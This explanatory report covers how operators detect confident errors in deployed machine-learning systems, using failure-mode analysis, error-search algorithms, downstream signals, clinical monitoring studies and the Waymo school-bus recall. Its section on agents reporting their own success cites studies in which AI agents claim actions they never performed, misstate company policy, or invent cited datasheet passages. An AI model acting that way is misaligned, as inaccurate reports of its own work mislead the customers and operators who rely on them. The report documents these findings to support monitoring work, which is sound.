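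Past incidents are another source of failure modes. At one site described in *Radiation incident learning in multi‐site centers* (2025), staff reported 20 events, which revealed 18 distinct failure modes. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (2024) found that 133 of 304 reports were relevant to the centre's existing analysis, including all six events that had adverse effects and 31 of 32 near misses. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failure modes to their list after reading their own incident reports.

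Other organisations' incidents can also be a source of hypotheses. The invented insurer could use the overwritten conversations that Pandey and Singh described to form a hypothesis about two processes updating the same claim. Like the hospital counts, though, incident reports cover only failures that people have discovered.

### Searching for unknown unknowns

Researchers in machine learning call a confident error an *unknown unknown*, and an error made with low confidence a *known unknown*.

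Attenberg and colleagues paid people to look for unknown unknowns in two classifiers that screened web pages for advertisers, one for hate speech and the other for adult content. Random checks were impractical for finding missed hate speech. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5 per cent of those pages, a checker has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss.

At first, workers had to wait up to several hours to learn whether they had fooled the classifier, so Attenberg and colleagues added immediate feedback. Workers then submitted the errors that were easiest to find, which were harmless pages that the classifier had labelled as offensive. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. In the final design, workers looked for one kind of error at a time. They earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error,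 with larger bonuses for errors the classifier made with higher confidence.

The comparison was a sample drawn evenly from all levels of confidence, which contains more errors than a purely random one.

| Share of checked pages that were errors | Paid search | Even sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | over 25% | 16% |

A quarter of the errors from the paid search were pages the classifier had passed as harmless with 100 per cent confidence. Most errors in the even sample were pages it had only narrowly got wrong. But the paid search looks more efficient than it was. Workers could see the classifier's answer before submitting a page and drop the pages it had got right, and the percentages don't count the time they spent on those.

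Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors had anything in common. They trained new models on the errors from the paid search, and these models could tell the wrongly passed pages from the wrongly blocked ones quite accurately. That would be hard if the errors were unrelated. The same models did poorly on errors from the even sample, which suggests that the two methods found different kinds of error.

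### The partition-and-bandit algorithm

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of cases, so people only had to check them. Their standard example is a classifier trained on black dogs and on cats that are white or brown. It learns to classify animals by colour, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat. The search has to find such errors without access to the training data or the model's internals.

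1. The operator picks a label that is costly to get wrong, such as "cat", and collects every case that the model gave this label with a confidence above 0.65.
2. A standard pattern-finding program lists short descriptions that fit some of these cases, such as "contains this patch of pale fur".
3. The algorithm picks descriptions one at a time until they cover every case. It prefers short descriptions that cover many new cases, and groups whose members resemble each other, both in their features and in the model's confidence, but differ from other groups.
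4. A person checks one randomly chosen case from each group.
5. The algorithm gives each group a score, which is its average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger for groups with few checks. The person checks a random case from the group with the highest score, and the scores change accordingly.
6. Step 5 repeats until the budget runs out, which in the experiments meant after checking 20 per cent of the cases.

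Choosing between groups in this way is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must spend money on several slot machines to find out which pays best. In the image experiment, finding an error added 1 to the score and each check subtracted 0.2, so a check scored 0.8 if it found an error and −0.2 if the case was correct. The method must also allow for groups running out of errors, because nobody checks the same case twice. It therefore multiplies each old result by the number of unchecked cases now left in the group, divided by the number left when the result came in. If a group had 90 unchecked cases then and has 45 now, the result counts half.

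Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, sentences labelled as objective or subjective, Amazon reviews, and pictures of cats and dogs. They created most of the errors themselves by removing certain kinds of case from the training data. The errors were more concentrated in a few groups than chance would produce. Their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, was about 32 to 37 per cent lower than if the cases had been shuffled at random among groups of the same size. On three of the four datasets, their bandit came closer than its rivals to the performance of an ideal searcher that always picks the most rewarding group, but on the Amazon reviews an existing bandit did slightly better. In the pictures, the bandit repeatedly searched groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and rarely searched the white cats.

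The method assumes that errors cluster and that the recorded features can distinguish the clusters. If the invented insurer stored the form version, the search could group the confident rejections on the new form, and the first claim checked from that group would very probably have been wrongly rejected. Without the form version or a proxy for it, the search might do no better than chance. The search also picks from existing cases, so it could not have found the fault before the first claims on the new form arrived. A person paid to fool the system could have found it earlier by moving the fields around on a test form.

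### What followed

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, later questioned whether these searches had found anything surprising. A well-calibrated model should be wrong on 35 per cent of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.65. They argued that a search which counts every error above 0.65 may therefore show only that the model is working as expected, and proposed looking for errors that occur more often than the confidence scores imply.

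Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, measured this by dividing the number of errors found by the number expected, which is the sum of one minus the confidence over all the checked cases. If somebody checks 50 cases at a confidence of 0.8, the expected number is 10, and finding 10 errors gives a ratio of 1. On two of their three image datasets, the algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues had a ratio of about 1, as did random sampling, so both found errors at about the rate the confidence scores predicted.

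Bennette and colleagues proposed searching for errors by measuring how little an image must be altered to change the classifier's answer. For each image, a program starts with a heavily altered version that the classifier labels differently, then reduces the alteration step by step for as long as the label stays different. It compares the remaining alteration with what is usual for images classified with the same confidence, and people check the images for which it is unusually small. On the cats and dogs, this found errors at four times the expected rate over the first 20 checks and at more than twice the expected rate over the first 50. Many of the errors were pale dogs or dogs on pale backgrounds. The advantage shrank as the search went on, presumably because the most suspicious images had already been checked. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*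 (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea beyond images by training a substitute model that imitates the original and shows in which direction to alter a case.

Researchers also continued to use people to search for errors. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) combined people and algorithms by summarising a model's confident decisions as readable rules and challenging workers with them. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public competition that rewarded participants for finding images that advanced models misclassified. For an operator today, the habit of looking for groups of errors and comparing their number with what the confidence scores imply matters more than any particular algorithm. A group that has more errors than the scores imply can become an error hypothesis, and its description goes in the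 "cases affected" field.

### Causes worth writing down

A team can start with the causes that apply to many systems. The examples come from the invented insurer unless a real study is named.

- A known category absorbs a new one. The insurer starts to cover electric scooters, and a system trained on cars, motorbikes and bicycles processes them as bicycles.
- An input changes its meaning, as when the policy number moves to the date's old position. A change of format can also do damage. Bennette and colleagues trained a classifier on colour photographs of faces and tested it on grey ones, and its accuracy fell from 98 to 81 per cent, mainly because of the missing colour.
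- A fact goes out of date. The insurer raises the amount that customers must pay towards each repair, but the document in which the system looks it up still gives the old figure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that changes in such a collection of documents can pass straight into a system's outputs.
- A question rests on a false premise. A customer asks how to book the replacement car included in a policy that includes none, and the system explains how to book it. Apple's on-device model often gave answers of this kind in the audit by Pandey and colleagues.
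- The system reports an action as done when it isn't. It tells a claimant that the payment is on its way, although its request to the payment software timed out. The claimant's file says "paid", and the bank account shows no payment.

The new category is the best documented of these, thanks to a study of plankton. Biologists photograph water samples automatically and use classifiers to count the organisms, but every lake and sea contains species and debris absent from the classifier's training data. In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on some of the categories in three image collections and held back the rest as unknowns.

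| Collection | Accuracy on known categories | Unknown images with confidence above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Baltic Sea, animal plankton | 97% | 28.0% |
| Swiss lake | 98% | 38.5% |
| Baltic Sea, plant plankton | 96% | 50.4% |

All three classifiers would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, because such a test contains only known categories. They put each unknown category mostly into one or a few known ones. On the Baltic animals, they mostly counted mussels as snails and often counted fibres as a type of small crustacean. This pattern covers all the unknown images, but a confidence threshold would let through only the confident ones.

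Because the errors cluster, they don't cancel out when biologists add up the counts. A sample full of mussels looks like a sudden abundance of snails. This is bad for the survey but makes the error easier to describe in advance. Biologists can hypothesize that the error would raise the snail count, then check a few dozen "snails" whenever that count rises. Similarly, the invented insurer could watch for a jump in bicycle claims after it starts to cover scooters.

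Rejecting uncertain images can also distort the counts, as the plankton study shows. On the Baltic animals, a threshold chosen for the best balance in detecting unknown images kept only 43 per cent of the known organisms, so common species seemed to be disappearing. A threshold chosen to keep the estimated mix of species accurate kept 92 per cent and cut the error in that mix from 0.50 to 0.12, on a scale where 0 means the estimated shares match the true ones and 1 means they don't overlap at all. Chen, Huang and colleagues ran these tests on artificial samples of 500 images each, and found that the benefit depends on how closely the samples used to set the threshold resemble what is in the real water.

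### Causes that nobody thought of

No team can list every cause in advance, and the hospital studies suggest that even careful teams miss a third or more of the incidents that people later report. Monitors that each cover one listed cause would miss the unlisted ones. But an operator can leave the cause field blank and start from the consequence. The invented insurer could write, "For some reason, the system confidently rejects valid claims that have something in common, and the claimants win their appeals." This description covers the redesigned form, a broken scanner and a faulty update to the customer database.

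For example, one of the incidents that Gilmore and Rowbottom's team had not foreseen was a technical fault that corrupted a treatment plan. The manufacturer judged the fault rare and unpredictable, but its consequence was easy to see because the machine could not deliver the plan. The team then added the fault to its list and gave it the best possible detectability rating. Gilmore and Rowbottom draw a more cautious lesson, that no advance analysis can be exhaustive and that hospitals also depend on general safeguards and the skill of their staff.

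A broad hypothesis gives a weaker signal than a specific one. Suppose half of the invented insurer's usual 200 daily errors are wrong rejections, and all wrongly rejected claimants are equally likely to appeal and win. The changed form would then raise successful appeals by about 39 per cent overall, but about fortyfold among claims made on that form. The insurer can recover some of the signal's strength by sorting appeals by form, region and repair shop, but this produces more false alarms. A broad hypothesis also doesn't show staff where to look after an alarm.

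Starting from the consequence also doesn't help when nobody records it. A wrongly paid claim, for example, doesn't halt anything the way the corrupted plan halted the machine. An operator should therefore write both specific hypotheses for the causes the team can name and broad ones for each serious harm that would leave a record. To test whether the broad ones catch faults that nobody listed, the operator can have someone outside the team plant a few.

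## Tracing a wrong output to the records it leaves

Staff can often fill in the record field of an error hypothesis by tracing what happens after one wrong output. Suppose the insurer's system misreads the date on a cracked windscreen claim made on the changed form.

| When (invented example) | What happens | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The system rejects the claim at 0.99 | A rejection with the reason "accident before start of policy" |
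| Monday night | The insurer posts the letter | An entry in the mailing log |
| Thursday | The claimant phones to object | A call logged as a contested decision |
| Week 4 | The repair shop asks who will pay its bill | A query from the shop |
| Month 3 | The claimant wins an appeal | A reversed decision |

The output (the rejection) leads to an action (the letter), which has consequences (an objection and an unpaid bill). The earliest records are the weakest evidence of an error. Monday's rejection looks like any correct one, and the won appeal is close to proof but comes last. The phone call is a reasonable compromise because it comes before the appeal and is stronger evidence than the rejection.

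Some wrong outputs leave no useful record. If an insurer wrongly rejects a windscreen claim and the customer pays for the windscreen without complaining, the entries are the same as for a correct rejection. The company will record a lost customer if that person later switches insurers, but customers leave for many reasons, so the loss is weak evidence of a wrong rejection.

### Five kinds of signal

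Later evidence can contradict an output. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) studies a hospital system that estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, within the next 6 to 12 hours. The clinical diagnosis supports or contradicts the estimate, but typically reaches the records 3 to 14 days later.

People can also reverse an output or object to it. The sepsis system logs whether clinicians acknowledge or override each alert. Many organisations have only an informal version of this. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run such systems in banking, financial technology, industry and online retail. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," because colleagues got in touch whenever they saw an unexpected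 output. An organisation can use these messages as a signal only if somebody counts them.

A third kind of signal is a total that doesn't reconcile. A participant in the same focus groups described a data-processing filter that had excluded a quarter of the team's data for a few months before the team noticed. Comparing the number of records before and after the filter would have revealed the loss at once, whereas nobody could have found it by inspecting the remaining records. The invented insurer could check every evening that the number of claims received equals the number paid, rejected or pending.

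The mix of outputs or actions can change too. One team in the focus groups expected its model to give a positive answer in about 5 per cent of cases, and would treat a jump to 20 per cent as a sign of trouble. But the cause may lie outside the model. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives the example of a website that suddenly records fewer visits from younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the traffic, a competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, or a data feed may have broken. The marketing campaign would be a harmless cause, and the operator has to check other records to rule it out.

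Finally, an expected follow-up may never come. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found that in simulated airline conversations, GPT-5 repeatedly agreed to do something once the customer had confirmed it, and then never issued the command. A missing event leaves no log entry, so the operator needs a list of what should follow each output and by when. Such a list could help the invented insurer find wrongly paid claims, which nobody appeals. A repair payment should lead to an invoice from a repair shop, and if none has arrived after two months, a claims handler has a reason to check the claim.

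The focus groups suggest that teams monitor a model's outputs more often than the resulting actions and outcomes. Participants in six of the seven sessions tracked statistics on predictions, but only four sessions included participants who tracked statistics on actions, and four included participants who tracked outcomes such as sales or prevented losses. Actions are worth monitoring separately because the rule that turns a score into an action can be wrong even when the score is right. One participant described configuration mistakes that the software accepts as valid, so it runs normally but takes the wrong action.

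Practitioners had reasons for neglecting outcomes. One team's product gave customers no way to send feedback, and other teams got feedback too late. So many things affect sales that teams struggled to tell whether a model had caused a small change. To reduce false alarms, one team acted only when several signals moved together, such as the share of missing inputs and the spread of predictions. Leest and colleagues recruited participants through LinkedIn, online communities and their own contacts, and two sessions took place at the same bank, so their counts suggest the range of practice but can't establish how common each habit is.

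### When an agent reports its own success

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by sending commands to other software, such as a booking system. It usually finishes by reporting what it did, and if the report is wrong, an operator who relies on it may count a failed task as done.

To prevent this, the operator can run a program that checks each action the agent claims to have taken against the database where the result should appear, and lists the claims that have no matching change. It should also list changes that the agent never mentioned. The program must read the database directly, because the agent's log shows only that the agent issued a command, and the command may have timed out. The program should also use an account that the agent cannot write to.

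Even if the claim and the state match, the agent may have broken a rule along the way, which Cao and colleagues call *corrupt success*. For example, an agent might refund the right amount but tell the customer about a refund policy that doesn't exist. The database would be correct, but the customer would plan their next trip around that false policy.

Cao and colleagues looked for such cases in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks scored mainly on whether the agent reached the right end state. Three models attempted each task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 judged the transcripts on whether the agent followed the company's policy, described that policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. The researchers counted a successful attempt as corrupt if it failed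 on any of these six points.

| Model and setting | Reported success | Success with all six points met | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

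In the shop, Mistral did better than Kimi on reported success but worse once the corrupt successes were removed. Comparing the agent's claims with its actions would have caught only some of the violations. In the corrupt airline successes, mismatches between the two made up 19 per cent of GPT-5's violations, 15 per cent of Mistral's and 2 per cent of Kimi's. Misstatements of policy made up 26 to 48 per cent. To find those, an operator has to check the conversation against the written policy or wait for a customer to act on the false information and complain.

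Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge flagged as corrupt and confirmed about 94 per cent of them. That check does not measure how many violations the judge missed, and the judge, GPT-5, was also grading its own transcripts. The six points count equally, however much harm a violation does, so the 78 per cent may include slips that an airline would tolerate.

Logs of an agent's commands can also expose right answers that the agent had no basis for. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, tested agents that look up values in the datasheets of electronic components for the chipmaker Infineon. A setting meant to keep answers in a fixed format blocked one model's commands, so it never opened a datasheet, yet it gave correct values and invented the passages it cited. The usual check compares only the value with the datasheet, so it scored these answers as successes,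 and only reading the log revealed the problem.

Ye and Lin then wrote two rules that flag an answer if the agent never navigated the document, or navigated it without searching the text or extracting a table. The rules raised no flags on 207 clean runs. They caught all 50 planted faults, but each fault withheld exactly the commands that the rules look for, so detection was almost certain. An agent that opens the document and misreads it would pass both rules, as the insurer's system would with the changed form.

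### Choosing a signal

A trace usually turns up more records than anyone can monitor. Four properties help in choosing which to monitor: how much more likely the record is after a wrong output than after a right one, how soon it appears, what share of wrong outputs produce it, and how independent it is of the model.

Suppose claimants contest 30 per cent of the invented insurer's wrong decisions within a week, and 0.4 per cent of its right ones. They are then 75 times as likely to contest a wrong decision as a right one. For simplicity, these figures treat all wrong decisions alike, although few people would contest a wrong payment.

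| Invented figures, contests per day | From wrong decisions | From right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims, before the change | 60 | 39 | 99 |
| All claims, after | 72 | 39 | 111 |
| The changed form, before | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The changed form, after | 12 | 0.04 | 12 |

The ratio multiplies the odds that a decision is wrong. Those odds are normally 200 to 9,800, or about 0.02, and a contest raises them to about 1.5, which means that 60 per cent of contested decisions are wrong. Contests are therefore useful for deciding which claims to re-examine, but the fault is still hard to see in their daily total. That total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10, so the rise from 99 to 111 is only about one standard deviation, and chance alone would produce a total that high about one day in eight. Even with an excellent signal, contests need to be counted separately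 for each form, because on the changed form they rise from one every two days to 12 a day, which anybody who saw that count would notice.

A lower ratio makes the rise in contests much smaller. If claimants contested 10 per cent of wrong decisions and 2 per cent of right ones, a ratio of 5, contests on the changed form would rise only from about 1 to 4 a day.

The insurer can estimate the ratio from its daily audits of 200 claims. After 50 days it would have about 200 wrong decisions and 9,800 right ones, and could count how many of each the claimants had contested. The estimate would be rough, with a 95 per cent range of about 50 to 110. The auditors would also have to wait a week before correcting the errors they find, or at least before telling the claimants, because claimants have no reason to contest a decision they know has been corrected.

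Delay matters because the fault keeps producing errors. The changed form leads to about 280 wrong decisions in the first week and about 3,600 before the first appeals succeed. Rejections rise even sooner than contests. If the insurer normally rejects 10 per cent of claims, it rejects about five a day on this form, and at least 40 on the first day after the change. But a rise in rejections can be correct, for instance during a run of fraudulent claims, whereas 12 contests a day are hard to explain without a fault. The insurer could pull out a few of the original forms when rejections rise, and treat the contests as confirmation. Overall rejections would rise by less than 4 per cent, so the insurer also needs to count rejections separately for this form.

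People contest 30 per cent of wrong decisions, so 28 of the 40 daily errors on the form go uncontested. The contests are enough to detect a lasting fault but not to find everyone it harmed, so after an alarm the insurer has to review all the claims on the form. Low coverage is more dangerous when it is uneven, because a fault that mainly affects people who rarely complain may leave hardly any contests. The system's decisions can also suppress the records that would show they were wrong.

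A downstream signal can easily lose its independence from the system it is meant to check. A claimant who phones to object knows when the accident happened and doesn't rely on the system. But the agent who answers may open the claim, see the misread date and explain that the policy had not begun. The insurer can therefore miss the fault if it counts only the decisions that its staff reverse, a problem it avoids by counting the objections.

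### Four clinical systems

The insurer's ratios are all invented, and real signals can be much weaker. Kopanitsa followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months each and compared their performance with several signals available without the patients' outcomes. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during that time.

The study used AUROC to measure how well each system's scores separated patients who had the outcome from those who didn't. It measured calibration by the *calibration slope*, which is 1 when differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.71, with no general shift up or down, a predicted risk of 90 per cent corresponds to an actual risk of about 83 per cent, and a predicted 10 per cent to about 17 per cent.

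| System | AUROC before use, in months 1–6 and later | Calibration slope at the same stages | Usual delay before the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration in hospital | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| D: adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

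After six months, systems A and B still ranked patients almost as well as before, but their calibration slopes had fallen by 0.13. A hospital that watched only AUROC would have noticed the decline later. This matters when staff act on a threshold, because a badly calibrated system puts too many or too few patients above it even if it ranks them correctly. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration consistently worsened first, but system D fits that pattern poorly. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while the confidence interval for its calibration slope still included 1.

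The study then examined which signals moved with the calibration slope, using standardised regression coefficients so that signals measured in different units could be compared. A more negative coefficient means that a rise in the signal went with a larger fall in the slope.

| Signal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
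| Alerts acknowledged or overridden | −0.07 | −0.06 | not available | not available |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The comparison gives little support for detecting errors from people's reactions. Clinicians' responses to alerts were the only signal in it that came from people reversing an output, and their association with worsening calibration was so weak that it may have been zero. The share of missing inputs, which a program can count before the model produces its output, had a much stronger association. In systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing included recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes.

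There are several possible explanations. A doctor sees one patient at a time and can't easily tell that a predicted risk of 30 per cent should have been 20. Clinicians also override alerts for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as having already started treatment. The study compared responses with calibration only at the level of whole systems, so it could have missed a cluster of overrides on one ward. There is no evidence here for any of these explanations. An operator who wants to rely on overrides should first measure how much more often they follow wrong outputs than right ones.

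Checking for missing inputs cannot replace downstream signals either, because the two detect different faults. On the invented insurer's changed form, the policy number fills the date field, so no input is missing.

The study covered only four systems in one organisation, so it can show that this pattern occurs, but not how often it occurs elsewhere. It is also observational, so missing inputs may have damaged calibration, or something else, such as new software or busier wards, may have caused both the missing inputs and the poorer calibration. Two quantities that drift over many months can be associated without either affecting the other, although the main combined analysis did allow for time. Establishing the cause would require restoring the missing inputs and checking whether calibration recovered. The study also excluded systems that their operators had retrained or adjusted, so it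 describes only unmodified models.

### Waymo and the school buses

In Austin, Texas, the most useful downstream records of a fault in driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came from the school district's bus cameras. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had fitted all its buses with stop-arm cameras in 2016 and used the footage to issue tickets. From the first week of the 2025 school year, the cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo taxis. In one, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

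Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. A long-standing feature was meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then treated themselves as blocking it and drove on to clear the road. The report gives no figures for the software's confidence.

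Waymo's own monitoring also partly worked. It picked up the first known case on 22 September, for which the company received no ticket, and its engineers investigated in October because cases had become more frequent. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It linked 12 tickets to the fault and reported no collisions.

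The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. At least four of them came after the update, CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and a district spokesperson told CBS News that the company had refused.

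At least one later violation happened differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A monitor built only around the September fault could have missed this failure of the human check, but the camera recorded the violation because it responds to the consequence, whatever the cause.

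Waymo defended itself with figures for the whole fleet. Its chief safety officer told CBS News that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week and that none of the violations had led to a collision. He said he was confident that the cars did better around school buses than human drivers. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 a week, the 24 violations in Austin and six that schools recorded in Atlanta amount to roughly one in 1,000 encounters or fewer, though violations that no camera recorded would raise that rate. Since the violations caused no collisions, the fault could not have changed the fleet's crash rate.

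Waymo may well be right about human drivers. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. The company also said that human drivers in the district had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year, but nobody can turn that into a rate to compare with Waymo's without knowing how often those drivers met a stopped bus. For detecting a fault, the better comparison is with the same cars before the September release, because a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still have become worse at one manoeuvre.

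In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents it had identified dated from after 17 November 2025. Most incidents could fall after the correction even if the weekly rate had dropped, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before it and the period afterwards was much longer. To judge the correction, the regulator needs the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after. Waymo says it has received no tickets of this kind since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

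## How the system's own decisions distort those records

The stop-arm cameras in Austin recorded violations regardless of what Waymo's software decided. Few downstream records are this independent of the system being monitored. A hospital's alerts change how doctors treat its patients, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and an insurer hears mostly from customers who lost money. An operator who ignores this may abandon a working system or keep a faulty one.

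### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital's system flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so without extra treatment. The share of alerts that are correct, known as the *positive predictive value*, is 60 per cent. If doctors treat all 100 patients and the treatment prevents two in three deteriorations, only 20 patients deteriorate. The other 80 alerts look false, although 40 of them were correct and led to treatment that worked.

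| Invented figures, per 100 alerts | Would deteriorate untreated | Patients treated | Still deteriorate | Alerts that look correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors ignore the alerts | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| Doctors treat everyone flagged | 60 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Doctors treat a random half | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40% |
| A fault halves the correct alerts, and doctors treat a random half | 30 | 50 | 20 | 20% |

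The system seems to improve when doctors stop trusting it, because fewer of its correct alerts lead to treatment. The same effect can also hide a fault. If doctors who used to treat every flagged patient become wary of the faulty alerts and treat only half, the apparent figure stays at 20 per cent.

Treatment also makes individual cases less informative. If nobody treated the flagged patients, we would know that any who stayed well had received false alerts. When doctors treat everyone, all 40 patients with false alerts stay well, and 40 of the 60 with correct alerts do too. Staying well is only 1.5 times as likely after a false alert as after a correct one.

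Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, reproduced the effect with a published hospital model. They simulated extra treatment for the patients the model flagged and changed some of the bad outcomes to good ones. The model's measured ability to rank patients by risk fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and effective, although its predictions had not changed. In another simulation, raising the probability of treatment by 0.16 made the positive predictive value look about 65 per cent lower than it was. A hospital that believed such figures might retrain or drop a useful model.

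### Monitoring a model that changes its outcomes

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues treat this as a causal problem in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023). Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient will make an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either books a follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one. The hospital wants to know how often the predictions would be right if every patient got the same treatment, such as no follow-up. But each patient gets only one of the two options, and the prediction influences which one.

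One solution is to give some patients more weight. If clinicians book follow-ups for 80 per cent of high-risk patients, the other 20 per cent show what happens without one, and the hospital can count each of them five times to represent the whole group. The hospital can estimate the follow-up rate from clinicians' decisions, or assign follow-ups by a lottery with known odds. Without a lottery, the method works only if the hospital has recorded everything that affects both the clinician's choice and the patient's outcome. It also fails if clinicians book a follow-up for every high-risk patient, which is more likely with an accurate model, because there are then no patients without a follow-up to count.

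Feng and colleagues combined three things a hospital could check with these two sources of data, which gave six monitoring strategies.

| What the hospital checks | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The average share of correct predictions | Easy to interpret | A failure in one group can hide in the average |
| The same share within chosen groups of patients | Can find a failure confined to one of those groups | Needs more data in advance, and works less well if the failure affects a different group |
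| Whether predicted risks are more extreme than actual ones | Needs no weighting | Harder to interpret, and a very small group can trigger it |

The check for extreme predictions is the closest to a test for confidently wrong outputs. It would flag a predicted risk of 95 per cent in patients whose actual risk is 70 per cent, even though most of those patients do return, as the model predicts.

Feng and colleagues compared the strategies in simulations. After 500 patients, they moved the actual risks 10 or 20 percentage points towards the middle, for all patients or only some, and for those with or without a follow-up. Each strategy had a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. The check for extreme predictions was consistently the best of the three at detecting the change. The design of the simulations partly explains this result, because moving the actual risks towards the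 middle makes the old predictions too extreme.

A naive monitor, which ignored the effect of treatment, was the fastest to detect a change that affected every patient, but only because the apparent share of correct alerts had already dropped when the model came into use. In other settings it was among the slowest.

Assigning follow-ups by lottery sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one, because the lottery left fewer of them. It made little difference to the check on extreme predictions. Feng and colleagues therefore consider that check, without a lottery, a reasonable choice for their example.

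The earlier *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) examines a simpler strategy of monitoring only the patients who received no extra treatment. Most of them are low-risk, so the algorithm's overall accuracy on them doesn't represent its accuracy on all patients. But the hospital can compare predicted and actual risk at each level of predicted risk, provided that treatment decisions depend only on recorded information. The comparison can also work if doctors use unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant, because it then cancels out when the hospital compares one period with another.

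In simulations, the doctors' trust hardly affected the time to an alarm when risks changed among low-risk and high-risk patients alike. When risks changed most among the highest-risk patients, heavy trust delayed the alarm substantially, because doctors treated nearly everyone above 50 per cent predicted risk and so removed them from the monitored group. This is a problem for detecting confidently wrong alerts, since the most confident alerts are the most likely to lead to treatment.

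Feng and colleagues also ran the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. The monitor started in December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020. Its chart suggested that the change had begun that May. The pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, so a real change is plausible. But this was one run with a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm, and nobody established the cause.

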